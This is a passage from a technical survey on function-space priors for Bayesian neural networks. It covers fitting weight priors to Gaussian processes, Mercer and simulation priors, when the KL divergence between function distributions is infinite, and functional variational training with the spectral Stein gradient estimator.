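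The minimum error is 0.2, at s = 0.6. The fit is much worse elsewhere. At year 10, the fitted prior has a standard deviation of 6, compared with 1 in the stated belief.

#### Fitting by KL divergence

Flam-Shepherd, Requeima and Duvenaud proposed fitting by KL divergence in 2017. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, splits the divergence from network to GP at the measurement points into two parts:

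KL(p_net‖p_GP) = −H(p_net) − E_net[log p_GP]

The second part is easy to estimate by sampling networks and evaluating the Gaussian density at their outputs. Computing H, the entropy of the network's outputs, requires their density, which has no closed form. Delaunoy estimates the gradient of H from samples.

Delaunoy works with a network that takes a scientific observation and returns a probability density for the parameters of the simulator that produced it. Such networks tend to be overconfident when trained on few simulations. Before training, the averaged prediction should be the prior density of the parameters, which is a constant C in these experiments. Delaunoy therefore chose a GP with mean C and standard deviation C/2, and fitted independent Gaussians over the weights to this GP, drawing new measurement points at every step. The user chooses the kernel, and Delaunoy suggests a periodic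 one for periodic problems.

On a standard synthetic problem, the fitted prior was almost perfectly calibrated before training, meaning that its 90% regions contained the true parameters about 90% of the time. None of the N(0, σ²) priors that Delaunoy tried was calibrated. After training on as few as about ten simulations, the predictions were cautious or only slightly overconfident. However, without cooling, the method could need several orders of magnitude more simulations than an ordinary network to give equally sharp predictions. Multiplying the KL term by 0.01 reduced the number of simulations needed but brought back some overconfidence.

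#### Fitting by Wasserstein distance

Tran and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance instead, which they can estimate from samples without knowing the density of the network's outputs. The estimate relies on a second network, the critic. The critic assigns a score to the function values at the measurement points, and a penalty keeps the slope of this score close to 1. The largest difference in average score that such a critic can achieve between GP draws and network draws estimates the distance. The algorithm repeats four steps:

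1. Draw a set of measurement points, from the training inputs and at random from the input range.
2. Draw functions from the GP and from the network's current prior, and evaluate them at those points.
3. Train the critic for several steps to widen the difference in scores.
4. Change ψ by one step to narrow it.

The target prior only has to be something one can sample, so it can be a single GP or a mixture of GPs with different length scales. The weight prior also needs a density, because the posterior sampler uses it later. Tran and colleagues offer three families of weight priors. The simplest has one Gaussian variance for the weights and one for the biases in each layer. The second makes those variances random, and the third transforms Gaussian weights through a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that can produce complicated joint distributions. Sampling the GP takes most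 of the computing time, because the time it needs grows with the cube of the number of measurement points.

#### Learning the activation as well

Sendera and colleagues fit both the variances and the activation φ in the covariance formula above, so that one wide hidden layer with Gaussian weights can match many kernels. Their activation is a tiny network with about five hidden units. They also replace the critic with the closed-form 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussians, whose means and covariances they estimate from 512 or 1,024 draws.

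The fit is only reliable over the range of inputs used for fitting. To extend that range, they offer activations made of sines and cosines with trainable frequencies, intended to give a covariance that depends only on the distance between inputs. As shown above, this differs from making the functions periodic. They also train a second network that maps GP settings such as the length scale to the matching variances and activation, so the user can change the length scale without refitting.

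Sendera and colleagues compared this approach with Tran and colleagues' three families on a regression problem with one input. The target was a GP with an RBF kernel of length scale 0.6 and amplitude 1. Tran and colleagues' networks had three layers of 50 tanh units. The table gives the 1-Wasserstein distance from the GP, before and after conditioning on data.

| Weight prior | Distance of prior | Distance of posterior |
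|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 7.49 | 6.59 |
| Random variances | 8.14 | 5.61 |
| Normalizing flow | 7.76 | 6.81 |
| Gaussian, one layer, learned activation | 7.02 | 10.76 |

The learned activation matched the GP's prior most closely and its posterior least closely, while random variances did the reverse. Sendera and colleagues nonetheless describe their results as equal or better overall. The differences between the priors are small, and two finite samples from the same GP would also be some distance apart, so the differences in the first column may not be meaningful. The posterior sampler may also have worked less well in one network than in another. Either way, a close match between priors at the measurement points is weak evidence that the trained network will behave like the GP.

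### Writing the weight density from the kernel

One can also write down a density on the weights that favours functions typical of the GP, without fitting settings to samples, as Matsubara, Oates and Briol did in 2021 with the ridgelet prior. A network with one hidden layer approximates an integral over all possible hidden units, so they choose the weights' covariance to make that integral behave like the GP.

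Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, point out two drawbacks of this approach. Evaluating the density requires inverting covariance matrices layer by layer, and the computation grows with the cube of the width. The error bound also contains a term proportional to D^(−1/d), where D is the number of points in the numerical integration and d is the number of inputs. Halving that term takes twice as many points with one input and 1,024 times as many with ten.

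Their alternative starts from Mercer's theorem. On a bounded range, a continuous kernel is a sum

k(x, x′) = Σₙ λₙ φₙ(x) φₙ(x′)

where the φₙ are fixed functions, often sine waves of increasing frequency (and no longer activations). A draw from the GP mixes these functions with independent Gaussian coefficients of variance λₙ. The Mercer prior applies the same Gaussian penalty to the network's function:

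log p(w) = −½ Σₙ cₙ(w)²/λₙ + constant, with cₙ(w) = ∫ f(x; w) φₙ(x) dx

If a slow wave has λ = 1 and a fast one has λ = 0.01, a coefficient of 0.5 lowers the log density by 0.125 for the slow wave and by 12.5 for the fast one.

Alberts and Bilionis sample from this density with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which follows a noisy gradient and adds random noise at every step. Each step uses a random selection of the φₙ and two separate random sets of inputs, one for each factor of cₙ², because squaring a single noisy estimate gives too large a value on average. The number of operations is proportional to the product of the numbers of steps, selected functions, inputs and weights. In their computationally demanding scenario, with 10,000 steps, 100 functions, 10,000 inputs and 2,500 weights, one independent draw takes about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations.

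The density depends on w only through the function, so weights that compute the same function get the same density, which was not true of the independent Gaussian. In ReLU networks, however, u and v can change without limit while uv stays fixed. The density is constant along that curve, so its integral over all weights is infinite unless the modeller also bounds the weights.

Cutting off the sum causes another problem. In practice, Alberts and Bilionis keep only the first K terms, so a function with no component along the functions in those terms gets no penalty, even though a GP built from the same terms would rule it out.

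This matters for their test of a periodic belief, which uses atmospheric CO₂ at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained on 48 measurements covering four years and predicted the next two years. The prior's mean was a rising straight line, and the prior used eleven functions with the known yearly period: a constant and five pairs of sines and cosines. With this prior, the seasonal cycle continued through the forecast and the uncertainty grew. But the truncated density only penalizes components that repeat yearly, so a wave with a seven-month period would get almost no penalty.

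The comparison with an independent Gaussian prior does not show what produced the cycle, because the two priors were used with different networks. The Mercer prior's network had 1,500 hidden units and an input layer of sines and cosines, while the other had three ordinary layers of 64 units. The input layer may explain much of the result. Running both priors on the same network would separate the effect of the prior from that of the network.

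The more detailed test used Brownian motion, a continuous random path so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. The first 20 terms account for 99% of its variance, but networks sampled with 20 terms were visibly too smooth. With about 1,000 terms, the distribution of values at a fixed time passed a statistical comparison with true Brownian motion, except near the start of the path. Widening the network from 1,000 to 2,500 units hardly helped.

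### Taking functions from a simulator

Engineers and scientists often have a simulator that is roughly right. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija et al., 2025) uses one as a prior. The method draws the simulator's unknown parameters from plausible ranges, runs it at the measurement points, and adds a draw from a GP that models what the simulator leaves out. Repeating this gives a sample of functions, from which the method estimates the gradient of the prior's log density. It then uses that gradient to train an ensemble of networks with F-SVGD, which pushes the networks' outputs apart.

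The user supplies the simulator, the parameter ranges, and the variance and length scale of the added GP. The method uses only the simulator's outputs, so the simulator doesn't need a formula. Each new set of measurement points requires new simulator runs and GP draws.

For the yearly cycle, the simulator could be a sine wave with a fixed period of twelve months, amplitude 1 and a random phase. Its variance at any time is 0.5, and values a year apart are identical. Adding a GP with standard deviation 0.1 and a length scale of a few weeks lowers their correlation to 0.98, which allows small departures from an exact cycle. This prior is more specific than the periodic kernel because it also fixes the shape of the cycle. A modeller who doesn't know the shape would need a simulator that varies it.

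In all their experiments, Treven and colleagues replace the simulator's distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. This loses information even for the sine wave, which never exceeds 1 in absolute value, while a Gaussian with variance 0.5 does so 16% of the time. When the prior is known to have several separate groups of functions, they recommend their more flexible estimator, which can represent them.

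One of their tests uses two observations of a sine-like function and a simulator that produces sinusoids with varying amplitude, frequency and slope. The network with a Gaussian weight prior fitted even the two observations poorly. A GP prior gave good predictions near the observations but inaccurate and very uncertain ones elsewhere. Fitting the simulator first and then correcting it with a network gave a good mean but too wide an uncertainty. The simulation prior gave an accurate mean and narrow uncertainty. This is a favourable case, since the simulator could produce functions much like the true one.

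A harder test was a radio-controlled car learning to park in reverse by drifting. The simulator was a simple bicycle model without tyre physics. With this prior, the car needed about half as many practice episodes as it did with the same learning method and no simulator. On a simulated pendulum, the method without the added GP fell behind as data accumulated, because no setting of the simplified simulator could reproduce friction and air resistance.

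Another sampler can take the simulator's place. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) train a network to imitate functions drawn from a modified GP. The network receives an input x and a random index z, and learns by squared error to return the value at x of the function with that index. Each index must keep its own function, or the network would learn only the average of all the functions. They then freeze this prior network and add a trainable one to it. Drawing a function then takes one pass through the network, with no n³ step. For a yearly cycle, one would train the prior network on draws from the periodic GP.

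Wang-Henderson and colleagues at the drug company Terray Therapeutics tested this on a simulated search for compounds that block EGFR, a protein targeted by cancer drugs. Of the 46,000 compounds in the pool, 13,201 were published inhibitors and the rest were computer-generated decoys. The method chose 25 compounds in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated the search with 20 random seeds. The ten best compounds it found were on average 9.0 times as potent as those from random selection, compared with 5.9 times for an untrained linear prior network. However, the decoys' potencies came from a modified GP similar to the one used for training, so the prior suited the test unusually well.

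### Functions that no network can compute

A GP with a chosen kernel, the limit of an infinitely wide network and a simulator can all produce functions that no finite network represents. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and time as its only input computes a piecewise linear function with at most one kink per hidden unit. A triangular wave with a yearly cycle has two kinks per year, so a network with 100 hidden units can follow it for at most about 50 years. After its last kink, the network's function continues in a straight line, so it can be periodic for all time only if it is constant.

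The fitted weight priors avoid this mismatch because they give probability only to functions the network can represent, but they approximate the stated belief mainly near the measurement points. They are ordinary distributions on weights, so standard posterior samplers work with them. The other priors have to be compared with the network in function space, where the KL divergence may be infinite.

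The Mercer prior doesn't entirely avoid the problem. For Brownian motion, its density involves the slope of the network's function, so the function must have a slope, which Brownian paths don't. As Alberts and Bilionis note, the set of functions for which the density makes sense has probability zero under the GP. Their sampled networks can therefore look like Brownian motion at any practical resolution without being possible draws from it.

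### Whether a kernel is better justified than a Gaussian on the weights

Researchers often choose kernels for convenience, which was also the complaint against independent Gaussian weights. Alberts and Bilionis built their periodic kernel by hand because the standard one has no closed-form φₙ. The RBF kernel didn't work well for them either, because its φₙ became numerically unstable after about 100 terms. Delaunoy set the length scales from a quantile of the distances between observations. These are reasonable engineering decisions, but they don't express beliefs about the function.

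This is not a strong objection for a time series, because a bad kernel is easy to recognize. Anyone can see that a prior correlation of 0.0003 between one January and the next is wrong for seasonal data, and can change the kernel. The variance of a weight in the third layer can't be checked this way.

The objection is much stronger for images. An RBF kernel on pixels bases the correlation on the distance between two images, and in high dimensions those distances barely vary. Suppose images have 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, and the values are independent with variance 1. The squared distance between two images averages 6,144, with a standard deviation of 157. If the length scale gives a typical pair a correlation of 0.37, most pairs lie between 0.36 and 0.38. The prior then gives almost no information about which images should have similar outputs. Real pixels are strongly correlated,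 so real distances vary more, but they still depend heavily on brightness and position. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can greatly change its distance from other images without changing what it shows. A convolutional network with independent Gaussian weights at least has some of the relevant structure built in.

One response is to apply the kernel to features from a trained network instead of raw inputs. Wang-Henderson and colleagues do this for molecules, representing each one by 768 numbers from a large chemistry model. Distances between such features are probably more meaningful than distances between pixels. But a length scale in 768 learned dimensions is about as hard to judge as the variance of a weight, so the modeller again has to draw functions from the prior and look at them.

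## Checking whether the divergence between functions is finite

If the prior assigns probability zero to the set of functions the network can compute, KL(Q‖P) is infinite for every Q. The ELBO is then minus infinity however well Q fits the data, so it cannot be used to choose between candidates for Q. For most choices of prior and posterior, one can check for this on paper before training or estimating anything.

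### Absolute continuity

The formula for KL uses a ratio of densities, and a density is probability per unit of volume. Matthews, Hensman and colleagues (2015) explain in *On Sparse Variational Methods and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence between Stochastic Processes* that function space has no useful notion of volume. Shifting a set should not change its volume, and small regions should have finite volume. In infinitely many dimensions, the only measure that meets both conditions gives every set a volume of zero. This is because a ball of radius 1 has room for infinitely many separate balls of radius ¼, each centred half a unit along a different axis. These small balls all have the same volume, and their total cannot exceed the large ball's finite volume, so each must have volume zero.

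The ratio of Q to P can exist even though neither has a density of its own. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In that case there is a function dQ/dP, the Radon–Nikodym derivative, which gives the relative weight of Q and P at each function. It equals q/p whenever the densities exist. The general definition is then

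KL(Q‖P) = average under Q of log(dQ/dP), if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P

KL(Q‖P) = ∞ otherwise

One event with positive probability under Q and zero probability under P is enough to prove that the divergence is infinite. If Q is a distribution over functions f(x) = wx and P is a GP with an RBF kernel, f(2) = 2f(1) is such an event.

Absolute continuity does not guarantee that the divergence is finite. For example, let Q be a Cauchy distribution on a single weight w, and let P be a Gaussian with unit variance. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, but the divergence from Q to P is infinite because log(dQ/dP) contains the term w²/2, whose average under Q is infinite.

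Sun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the divergences between the distributions of the functions' values at finite sets of inputs. If the divergence is infinite at any one of these sets, it is therefore infinite between the full distributions, but a finite value at one set doesn't show that the full divergence is finite, because the value may grow without bound as one adds inputs.

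### One architecture for prior and posterior

The easiest case is a prior and posterior that are both distributions over the weights of the same network. The data processing inequality says that applying the same map to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Let g be the map from weights to functions, and write Q_w and P_w for the two distributions over weights. Their pushforwards are Q and P, so

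KL(Q‖P) ≤ KL(Q_w‖P_w)

If only one weight setting produces each function, g has an inverse that recovers the weights from the function. Applying the inequality to this inverse gives KL(Q_w‖P_w) ≤ KL(Q‖P), so the two divergences are equal. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) give this argument in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*. They credit the inequality to earlier work by Ma and colleagues, and use linear regression, where the two divergences are equal, as a benchmark for estimators.

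When several weight settings give the same function, one can also work out the size of the gap. Splitting each distribution over weights into a distribution over functions and a conditional distribution over the weights for each function gives

KL(Q_w‖P_w) = KL(Q‖P) + average under Q of KL(Q(w | f)‖P(w | f))

The last term compares how Q and P divide probability among weights that compute the same function. In a tanh network with one hidden layer of h units, the usual independent Gaussian prior divides its probability equally among 2ʰ × h! equivalent settings of the weights, while a narrow Q around one peak puts nearly all of its probability on one of them. The term is then about log(2ʰ × h!), which is 22 nats for 10 units and 433 for 100. It hardly affects training, since it stays nearly constant while Q remains around one peak, but a generalization bound computed from the weights includes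 all of it.

The extra term is zero for the exact posterior. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the function, so Bayes' rule leaves the relative probabilities of equivalent weights unchanged. The gap therefore comes from the approximation, not from the symmetries alone.

Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) rely on the data processing inequality in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their prior on functions is the pushforward of a prior on weights, and they conclude that the divergence is finite whenever Q_w is absolutely continuous with respect to P_w. This is not true in general, as the Cauchy example shows, but it holds for the Gaussians they use. With this prior, the user must again express beliefs through weights, which Cinquin and Bamler object to.

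The guarantee can also fail once one approximates the network. Rudner and colleagues replace it with a linearized network, the first-order expansion

f(x; m) + J(x; m)(w − m)

where J is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Gaussian weights then give a GP. But they expand around the mean of Q for one distribution and around the mean of P for the other, so the two distributions no longer share a map.

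Linearization can make a finite divergence infinite, as with the network f(x) = tanh(wx), where w is N(0, 1) under P and N(1, 0.1) under Q. Each function corresponds to exactly one value of w, so the divergence between functions equals that between weights, 1.20 nats. If we linearize the network around each distribution's mean weight, its values at x = 1 and x = 2 lie on the line through (0, 0) with direction (1, 2) under P, and on the line through (0.76, 0.96) with direction (0.42, 0.14) under Q. The lines cross at a single point, which has probability zero under both distributions, so the divergence is infinite. A large network usually has far more weights than measurement points, so an estimate computed this way can still be finite.

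### A network against a Gaussian process

GP priors motivated much of this research, but Burt and colleagues prove that KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q) are both infinite if P is a non-degenerate GP and Q is the pushforward of any distribution over the weights of a locally Lipschitz model. A model is locally Lipschitz if, near any weight setting, a small change in the weights changes the output at a given input by at most a constant times the size of the change. Networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units are all locally Lipschitz.

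The proof counts dimensions. Suppose the network has k weights.

1. Choose k + 1 inputs at which the GP's covariance matrix has full rank. The GP's values there have an ordinary density in k + 1 dimensions.
2. Consider all the output vectors the network can produce at these inputs. Cut a unit cube of weights into small cubes of side δ. There are δ⁻ᵏ of them, and the outputs from each fit into a region whose volume is at most a constant times δᵏ⁺¹. The total volume is at most a constant times δ, which one can make as small as one likes, so it is zero.
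3. This set of outputs therefore has probability 0 under the GP, but probability 1 under the network.

Evaluating a function at chosen inputs is also a map, so by the data processing inequality the divergence between the functions is infinite too. The complement of the set has probability 1 under the GP and 0 under the network, so the divergence is also infinite in the other direction. Two distributions that an event separates in this way are called mutually singular. The Lipschitz condition is necessary because a map that is only continuous can raise the dimension. For example, Peano's space-filling curve maps a line segment onto a square.

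With Gaussian noise on the observations, the likelihood is positive for every function, so the GP's prior and posterior assign probability zero to the same events. Every network's KL divergence from the posterior is therefore infinite, as it is from the prior, and minimizing it is meaningless.

Cinquin and Bamler attribute the infinite divergence to Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), but that paper, *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, cites Burt and colleagues for the point. This is probably a referencing error, because Cinquin and Bamler's bibliography lists the paper by Wild and colleagues twice, as 2022a and 2022b, and omits Burt and colleagues. Sun and colleagues warned in 2019 that the divergence may be infinite if the prior gives probability zero to the functions a network can represent, and Burt and colleagues proved this a year later.

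#### How the divergence grows

A small Gaussian example shows how the divergence becomes infinite. At M inputs, let the prior be P = N(0, I), so that the values are independent with variance 1. Let Q have one random weight that moves all the values along a fixed direction v of length 1, plus a little independent noise of variance ε:

Q = N(0, vvᵀ + εI)

Along v, the variance of Q is 1 + ε, nearly the same as under P. In the other M − 1 directions it is only ε. The Gaussian formula gives

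KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ 1 + Mε − M − log(1 + ε) − (M − 1) log ε ]

| Inputs M | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 179 | 634 |

Each input after the first adds 1.8 nats to KL(Q‖P) when ε = 0.01 and 6.4 nats when ε = 0.000001. Without the noise, Q's covariance has rank 1 and the divergence is infinite for two or more inputs. KL(P‖Q) grows much faster as ε shrinks. For ten inputs, it is 425 nats when ε = 0.01 and about 4.5 million nats when ε = 0.000001.

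On a computer, rounding errors can have the same effect as ε. If variances that should be zero are computed as 10⁻¹⁶, the divergence for ten inputs is 161 nats, which reflects rounding error more than the network. Sun and colleagues encountered this kind of instability with GP priors and added a little Gaussian noise to the function values under both distributions. Cinquin and Bamler argue that the infinite divergence explains the instability. They add that rounding also causes problems for the method of Rudner and colleagues, because it can make two distributions with the same support appear to have different supports.

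#### When both sides are Gaussian processes

Full rank does not guarantee a finite divergence. By the Feldman–Hájek theorem, any two Gaussian distributions over functions are either mutually singular or equivalent (each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other). If they are equivalent, the KL divergence is finite.

The condition on the covariances is easiest to see when one can choose directions along which the coordinates are independent under both distributions. Let r be the ratio of Q's variance to P's along one direction. If the means agree, that direction contributes

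½ (r − 1 − log r)

to the divergence, or about (1 − r)²/4 when r is close to 1. The total is finite only if no ratio is zero and the ratios approach 1 fast enough for the sum of (1 − r)² to converge. A linearized network with p weights has at most p directions with any variance, so against a non-degenerate GP all the remaining ratios are zero. Cinquin and Bamler prove the infinite divergence for linearized networks this way.

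The theorem also implies that the divergence can be infinite between GPs that most people would consider interchangeable. Suppose P has a non-degenerate kernel k and Q has the kernel 1.1k, with the same mean. Every ratio is then 1.1 and contributes 0.0023 nats, so the divergence is 2.3 nats at a thousand inputs but infinite over all inputs. If both GPs use an RBF kernel, shifting the mean of one by a function with a kink also makes the divergence infinite.

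### Networks of different widths

Replacing the GP with a network prior doesn't make the divergence finite if the architectures differ. Burt and colleagues prove that the divergence between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer and different numbers of units is infinite if both weight distributions have densities.

With one input, each hidden unit adds a kink where it switches on or off. Two kinks coincide, or one disappears, only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, which has probability zero. So with probability 1, a function sampled from a network with 10 units has 10 kinks, and one from a network with 11 units has 11. Counting the kinks therefore shows which network produced the function. For several inputs, the same argument works along a line through input space.

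Burt and colleagues conjecture that the divergence is also infinite for most pairs of different architectures, apart from trivial exceptions such as an extra unit whose outgoing weight is always zero. A prior that mixes widths also avoids this. If P uses 10 or 11 units with equal probability, a Q with 10 units has a finite divergence from P whenever its divergence from the 10-unit prior is finite. The mixture adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to that divergence.

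### Two finite cases with a Gaussian process prior

A GP prior does not always lead to an infinite divergence. The exact posterior has a finite one if the observations are noisy. Matthews and colleagues write Bayes' rule for functions as a density ratio:

dP_D/dP (f) = p(D | f) / p(D)

where P_D is the posterior. The likelihood depends only on the function's values at the observed inputs, so the ratio does too. Sun and colleagues show that the divergence from posterior to prior over all functions therefore equals the divergence between their values at the observed inputs.

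In the earlier GP with an RBF kernel and variance 1, f(1) has prior N(0, 1). After one observation y = 1 at x = 1 with noise variance 0.25, its posterior is N(0.8, 0.2). The posterior also differs from the prior at other inputs, but only because f(1) has changed, since the distribution of the rest of the function given f(1) is the same as before. The divergence over the whole function is therefore the divergence at f(1), which is 0.725 nats, the same as in the one-weight model. The divergence grows as the noise shrinks, reaching 6.9 nats at a noise variance of 0.000001. It is infinite with no noise, because the posterior then puts all its probability on f(1) = 1, an event with probability zero under the prior.

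Sparse GPs generalize this idea. A sparse GP avoids the roughly N³ operations of exact inference on N data points by using a smaller set Z of M inputs, the inducing points. The user fits a distribution Q_Z to the function's values there and lets the prior determine everything else given those values. The ratio dQ/dP then depends only on the values at Z, and Matthews and colleagues obtain

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_Z‖P_Z)

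This is an ordinary divergence in M dimensions, which has a closed form if Q_Z is Gaussian. It can be used directly in the ELBO, and the number of operations falls to about NM². With 100,000 data points and 1,000 inducing points, that is about 10¹¹ operations instead of 10¹⁵.

The inducing points can be anywhere. In the example with one observation, an inducing point at x = 1 recovers the exact posterior. If it is at x = 2 and the kernel has ℓ = 1, the best Q_Z is N(0.98, 0.40), and its divergence from the prior is 0.64 nats. The ELBO is −2.75, compared with log p(D) = −1.43, so Q is 1.32 nats from the posterior. This is a poor approximation, but its divergence is finite, so an optimizer can improve it by moving the inducing point towards the observation.

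Like a network, a sparse GP has a finite number of fitted parameters, but its draws are not confined to a finite-dimensional set. Fixing a network's weights fixes the whole function, whereas fixing a sparse GP's values at Z still lets the function vary everywhere else, as it does under the prior conditioned on those values.

Matthews and colleagues also warn about a variant in which the inducing variables are extra random quantities instead of values of the function. Including them can make the divergence larger than the divergence between functions, so reducing it does not always improve the approximation to the original posterior. The two divergences are equal if the function determines the extra quantities, for example when they are integrals of the function.

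### Infinite divergence between similar functions

Burt and colleagues stress that an approximation can be good even when its divergence is infinite. They point to random Fourier features, which approximate a GP by a finite sum of waves with random frequencies. Such a sum has finitely many parameters, so its divergence from a non-degenerate GP is infinite, but the method works well in practice.

This can happen with just two nearby inputs. Under an RBF kernel with τ = ℓ = 1, function values at inputs 0.1 apart have correlation 0.995. Suppose Q replaces both values with their average. The GP assigns probability zero to the two values being exactly equal, so KL(Q‖P) is infinite, even though averaging typically changes each value by only 0.05, compared with the function's standard deviation of 1.

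For ReLU networks, the divergence can be infinite because of an event too rare to show up in samples. In the earlier network with one hidden layer and an output bias, all the hidden units may be inactive at both x = 1 and x = 2, so that both outputs equal the bias. If all the input weights and hidden biases are N(0, 1), this happens with probability 0.0003 with 10 units and about 10⁻³⁵ with 100. A non-degenerate GP gives equal values probability zero, so the divergence from the network to the GP is already infinite on these two inputs alone.

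*Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (Celli and Peccati, 2025) provides more general evidence. It studies fully connected networks of width n with Gaussian weights whose variances scale as 1/n. At any fixed, finite set of inputs, and under a condition that rules out degenerate limits, the outputs approach those of the limiting GP at rate 1/n in both 2-Wasserstein distance and total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A similar result holds for the posteriors if the likelihood is bounded and continuous. The paper also bounds the KL divergence, but only under stricter conditions, which the ReLU network above violates because all its units can be inactive at once.

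This does not contradict Burt and colleagues. Their results extend to total variation, and give a distance of 1, the maximum, between a network and a non-degenerate GP over all inputs. Celli and Peccati keep the set of inputs fixed as the network widens, whereas the dimension-counting proof of Burt and colleagues takes a fixed network and adds inputs until they outnumber its weights and biases. A network with 1,000 hidden units and a one-dimensional input has 3,001 weights and biases, so the proof needs values at 3,002 inputs. At 50 inputs, the network and the GP may be almost indistinguishable.

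An infinite divergence is therefore a reason to change the training objective, but not to reject the network. But a PAC-Bayes bound gives no guarantee when KL(Q‖P) is infinite, no matter how well Q predicts.

The table gives the verdict for KL(Q‖P) over all inputs, assuming that there are infinitely many possible inputs.

| Posterior Q | Prior P | KL(Q‖P) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with Gaussian weights | Same network, different Gaussian weights | Finite | At most the divergence between the weights |
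| Network linearized around the mean of Q | Same network linearized around the mean of P | Usually infinite | The two expansions produce different sets of functions |
| ReLU, tanh or sigmoid network | Non-degenerate GP | Infinite | The network's outputs fill zero volume at enough inputs |
| ReLU network with one hidden layer | Same type of network with a different width | Infinite | The numbers of kinks differ |
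| GP with kernel 1.1k | Non-degenerate GP with kernel k | Infinite | Every input adds 0.0023 nats |
| Exact posterior from noisy data | Its own GP prior | Finite | Equals the divergence at the observed inputs |
| Sparse GP | The GP it approximates, before seeing data | Finite | Equals the divergence at the inducing points |

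## Estimating the divergence from function values at chosen inputs

A computer can evaluate a function at only finitely many inputs, so a practical estimate of KL(Q‖P) has to use the function's values at a finite set of measurement points. The supremum theorem of Sun and colleagues, mentioned earlier, justifies this:

KL(Q‖P) = supremum over all finite sets X of KL(Q_X‖P_X)

Here Q_X and P_X are the distributions of the function's values at the inputs in X. By the data processing inequality, no finite set can give more than the full divergence. The proof that finite sets come arbitrarily close to it has three steps:

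1. Divide the space of functions into finitely many events E and add up Q(E) log[Q(E)/P(E)]. The KL divergence is the supremum of this sum over all such divisions.
2. Each event depends on the function's values at a countable list of inputs at most, so the same is true of a finite division.
3. The divergence at a countable list of inputs is the limit of the divergences at its first n inputs as n grows.

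A finite set of inputs therefore gives either the exact divergence or an underestimate. For the GP with an RBF kernel, τ = ℓ = 1 and one noisy observation at x = 1, the full divergence from posterior to prior is 0.725 nats, so the shortfall can be at most 0.725 nats.

| Measurement points | KL(Q_X‖P_X) |
|---|---|
| x = 3 | 0.006 |
| x = 2 | 0.145 |
| x = 0 and x = 2 | 0.314 |
| Any set that includes x = 1 | 0.725 |
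| One point drawn uniformly between −4 and 6, on average | 0.097 |

Adding a point never lowers the value, but a random point captures only 13% of the divergence on average.

### Functional variational neural networks

Sun and colleagues used this theorem to build a training method called the functional variational Bayesian neural network. With the supremum in the ELBO, training adjusts Q to raise the objective while an adversary moves the measurement points to lower it. They tried this version, and it generalized poorly. The divergence is likely to be largest near the training data, where the posterior has moved furthest from the prior, so the adversary tends to put the points there (at x = 1 in the table above). Training then doesn't make the network follow the prior in regions without data, where the prior matters most.

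They therefore replaced the supremum with an average over random sets. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and some random inputs from the region where predictions are needed. Together, these are the measurement points.
2. Draw several sets of weights from Q and run the network at the measurement points.
3. Estimate the gradient of the KL divergence from the resulting function values.
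4. Combine it with the gradient of the log-likelihood on the batch, and update Q.

The third step is difficult because the density q of the network's outputs has no closed form. Let f be the vector of function values at the measurement points and φ the adjustable settings of Q. The gradient is

∇_φ KL(Q_X‖P_X) = average under Q of (∂f/∂φ)ᵀ [∇ log q(f) − ∇ log p(f)]

For a single value f = μ + σε with prior N(0, 1), the bracket ∇ log q(f) − ∇ log p(f) is −ε/σ + μ + σε. Averaging it gives μ, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to μ. Averaging its product with ε gives σ − 1/σ, the derivative with respect to σ. The calculation uses the two densities only through the gradients of their logarithms. Backpropagation supplies ∂f/∂φ, and a zero-mean GP prior with covariance matrix K has ∇ log p(f) = −K⁻¹f, so the only remaining unknown is ∇ log q(f).

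#### The spectral Stein estimator

Shi, Sun and Zhu (2018), in *A Spectral Approach to Gradient Estimation for Implicit Distributions*, show how to estimate this gradient from samples alone. Take functions ψ₁, ψ₂, … that are orthonormal under q, meaning that the average of ψᵢψⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. If ∇ log q is a weighted sum of these functions, the weight on ψⱼ is the average of ψⱼ ∇ log q. Since ∇ log q = ∇q/q, this average is the integral of ψⱼ∇q, and integration by parts turns it into minus the average of ∇ψⱼ. This step is a form of Stein's identity, and it gives

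∇ log q(f) = −Σⱼ E_q[∇ψⱼ] ψⱼ(f)

The right side contains only averages under q, which one can estimate by sampling from q. The ψⱼ are the eigenfunctions of a kernel on the vectors f. This kernel is separate from any kernel in the prior. The estimator approximates the eigenfunctions from the kernel's values at the samples and keeps the first few terms.

With a linear kernel and q = N(0, s²), the only eigenfunction is f/s. Its derivative is 1/s, so the formula gives −f/s², which is exactly right. For a zero-mean Gaussian q over M measurement points, it gives −Σ⁻¹f, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. The estimator replaces Σ with the covariance of S samples, which makes the inverse too large by a factor of S/(S − M − 1) on average. For 100 samples, this factor is 1.12 with 10 points, 2.04 with 50 and 11.1 with 90. With more than 100 points, the inverse doesn't exist. Dropping the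 later terms prevents these problems, but it also removes the directions in which Q varies least. Those directions add a lot to the KL divergence if Q is much narrower than the prior there.

Unlike earlier estimators, this one can also estimate the gradient of a log density at points outside the sample. Sun and colleagues need this for priors they can sample from but whose density they cannot compute, such as random piecewise constant functions, because they must evaluate ∇ log p at functions drawn from Q rather than from the prior.

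#### Noise and the weight of the KL term

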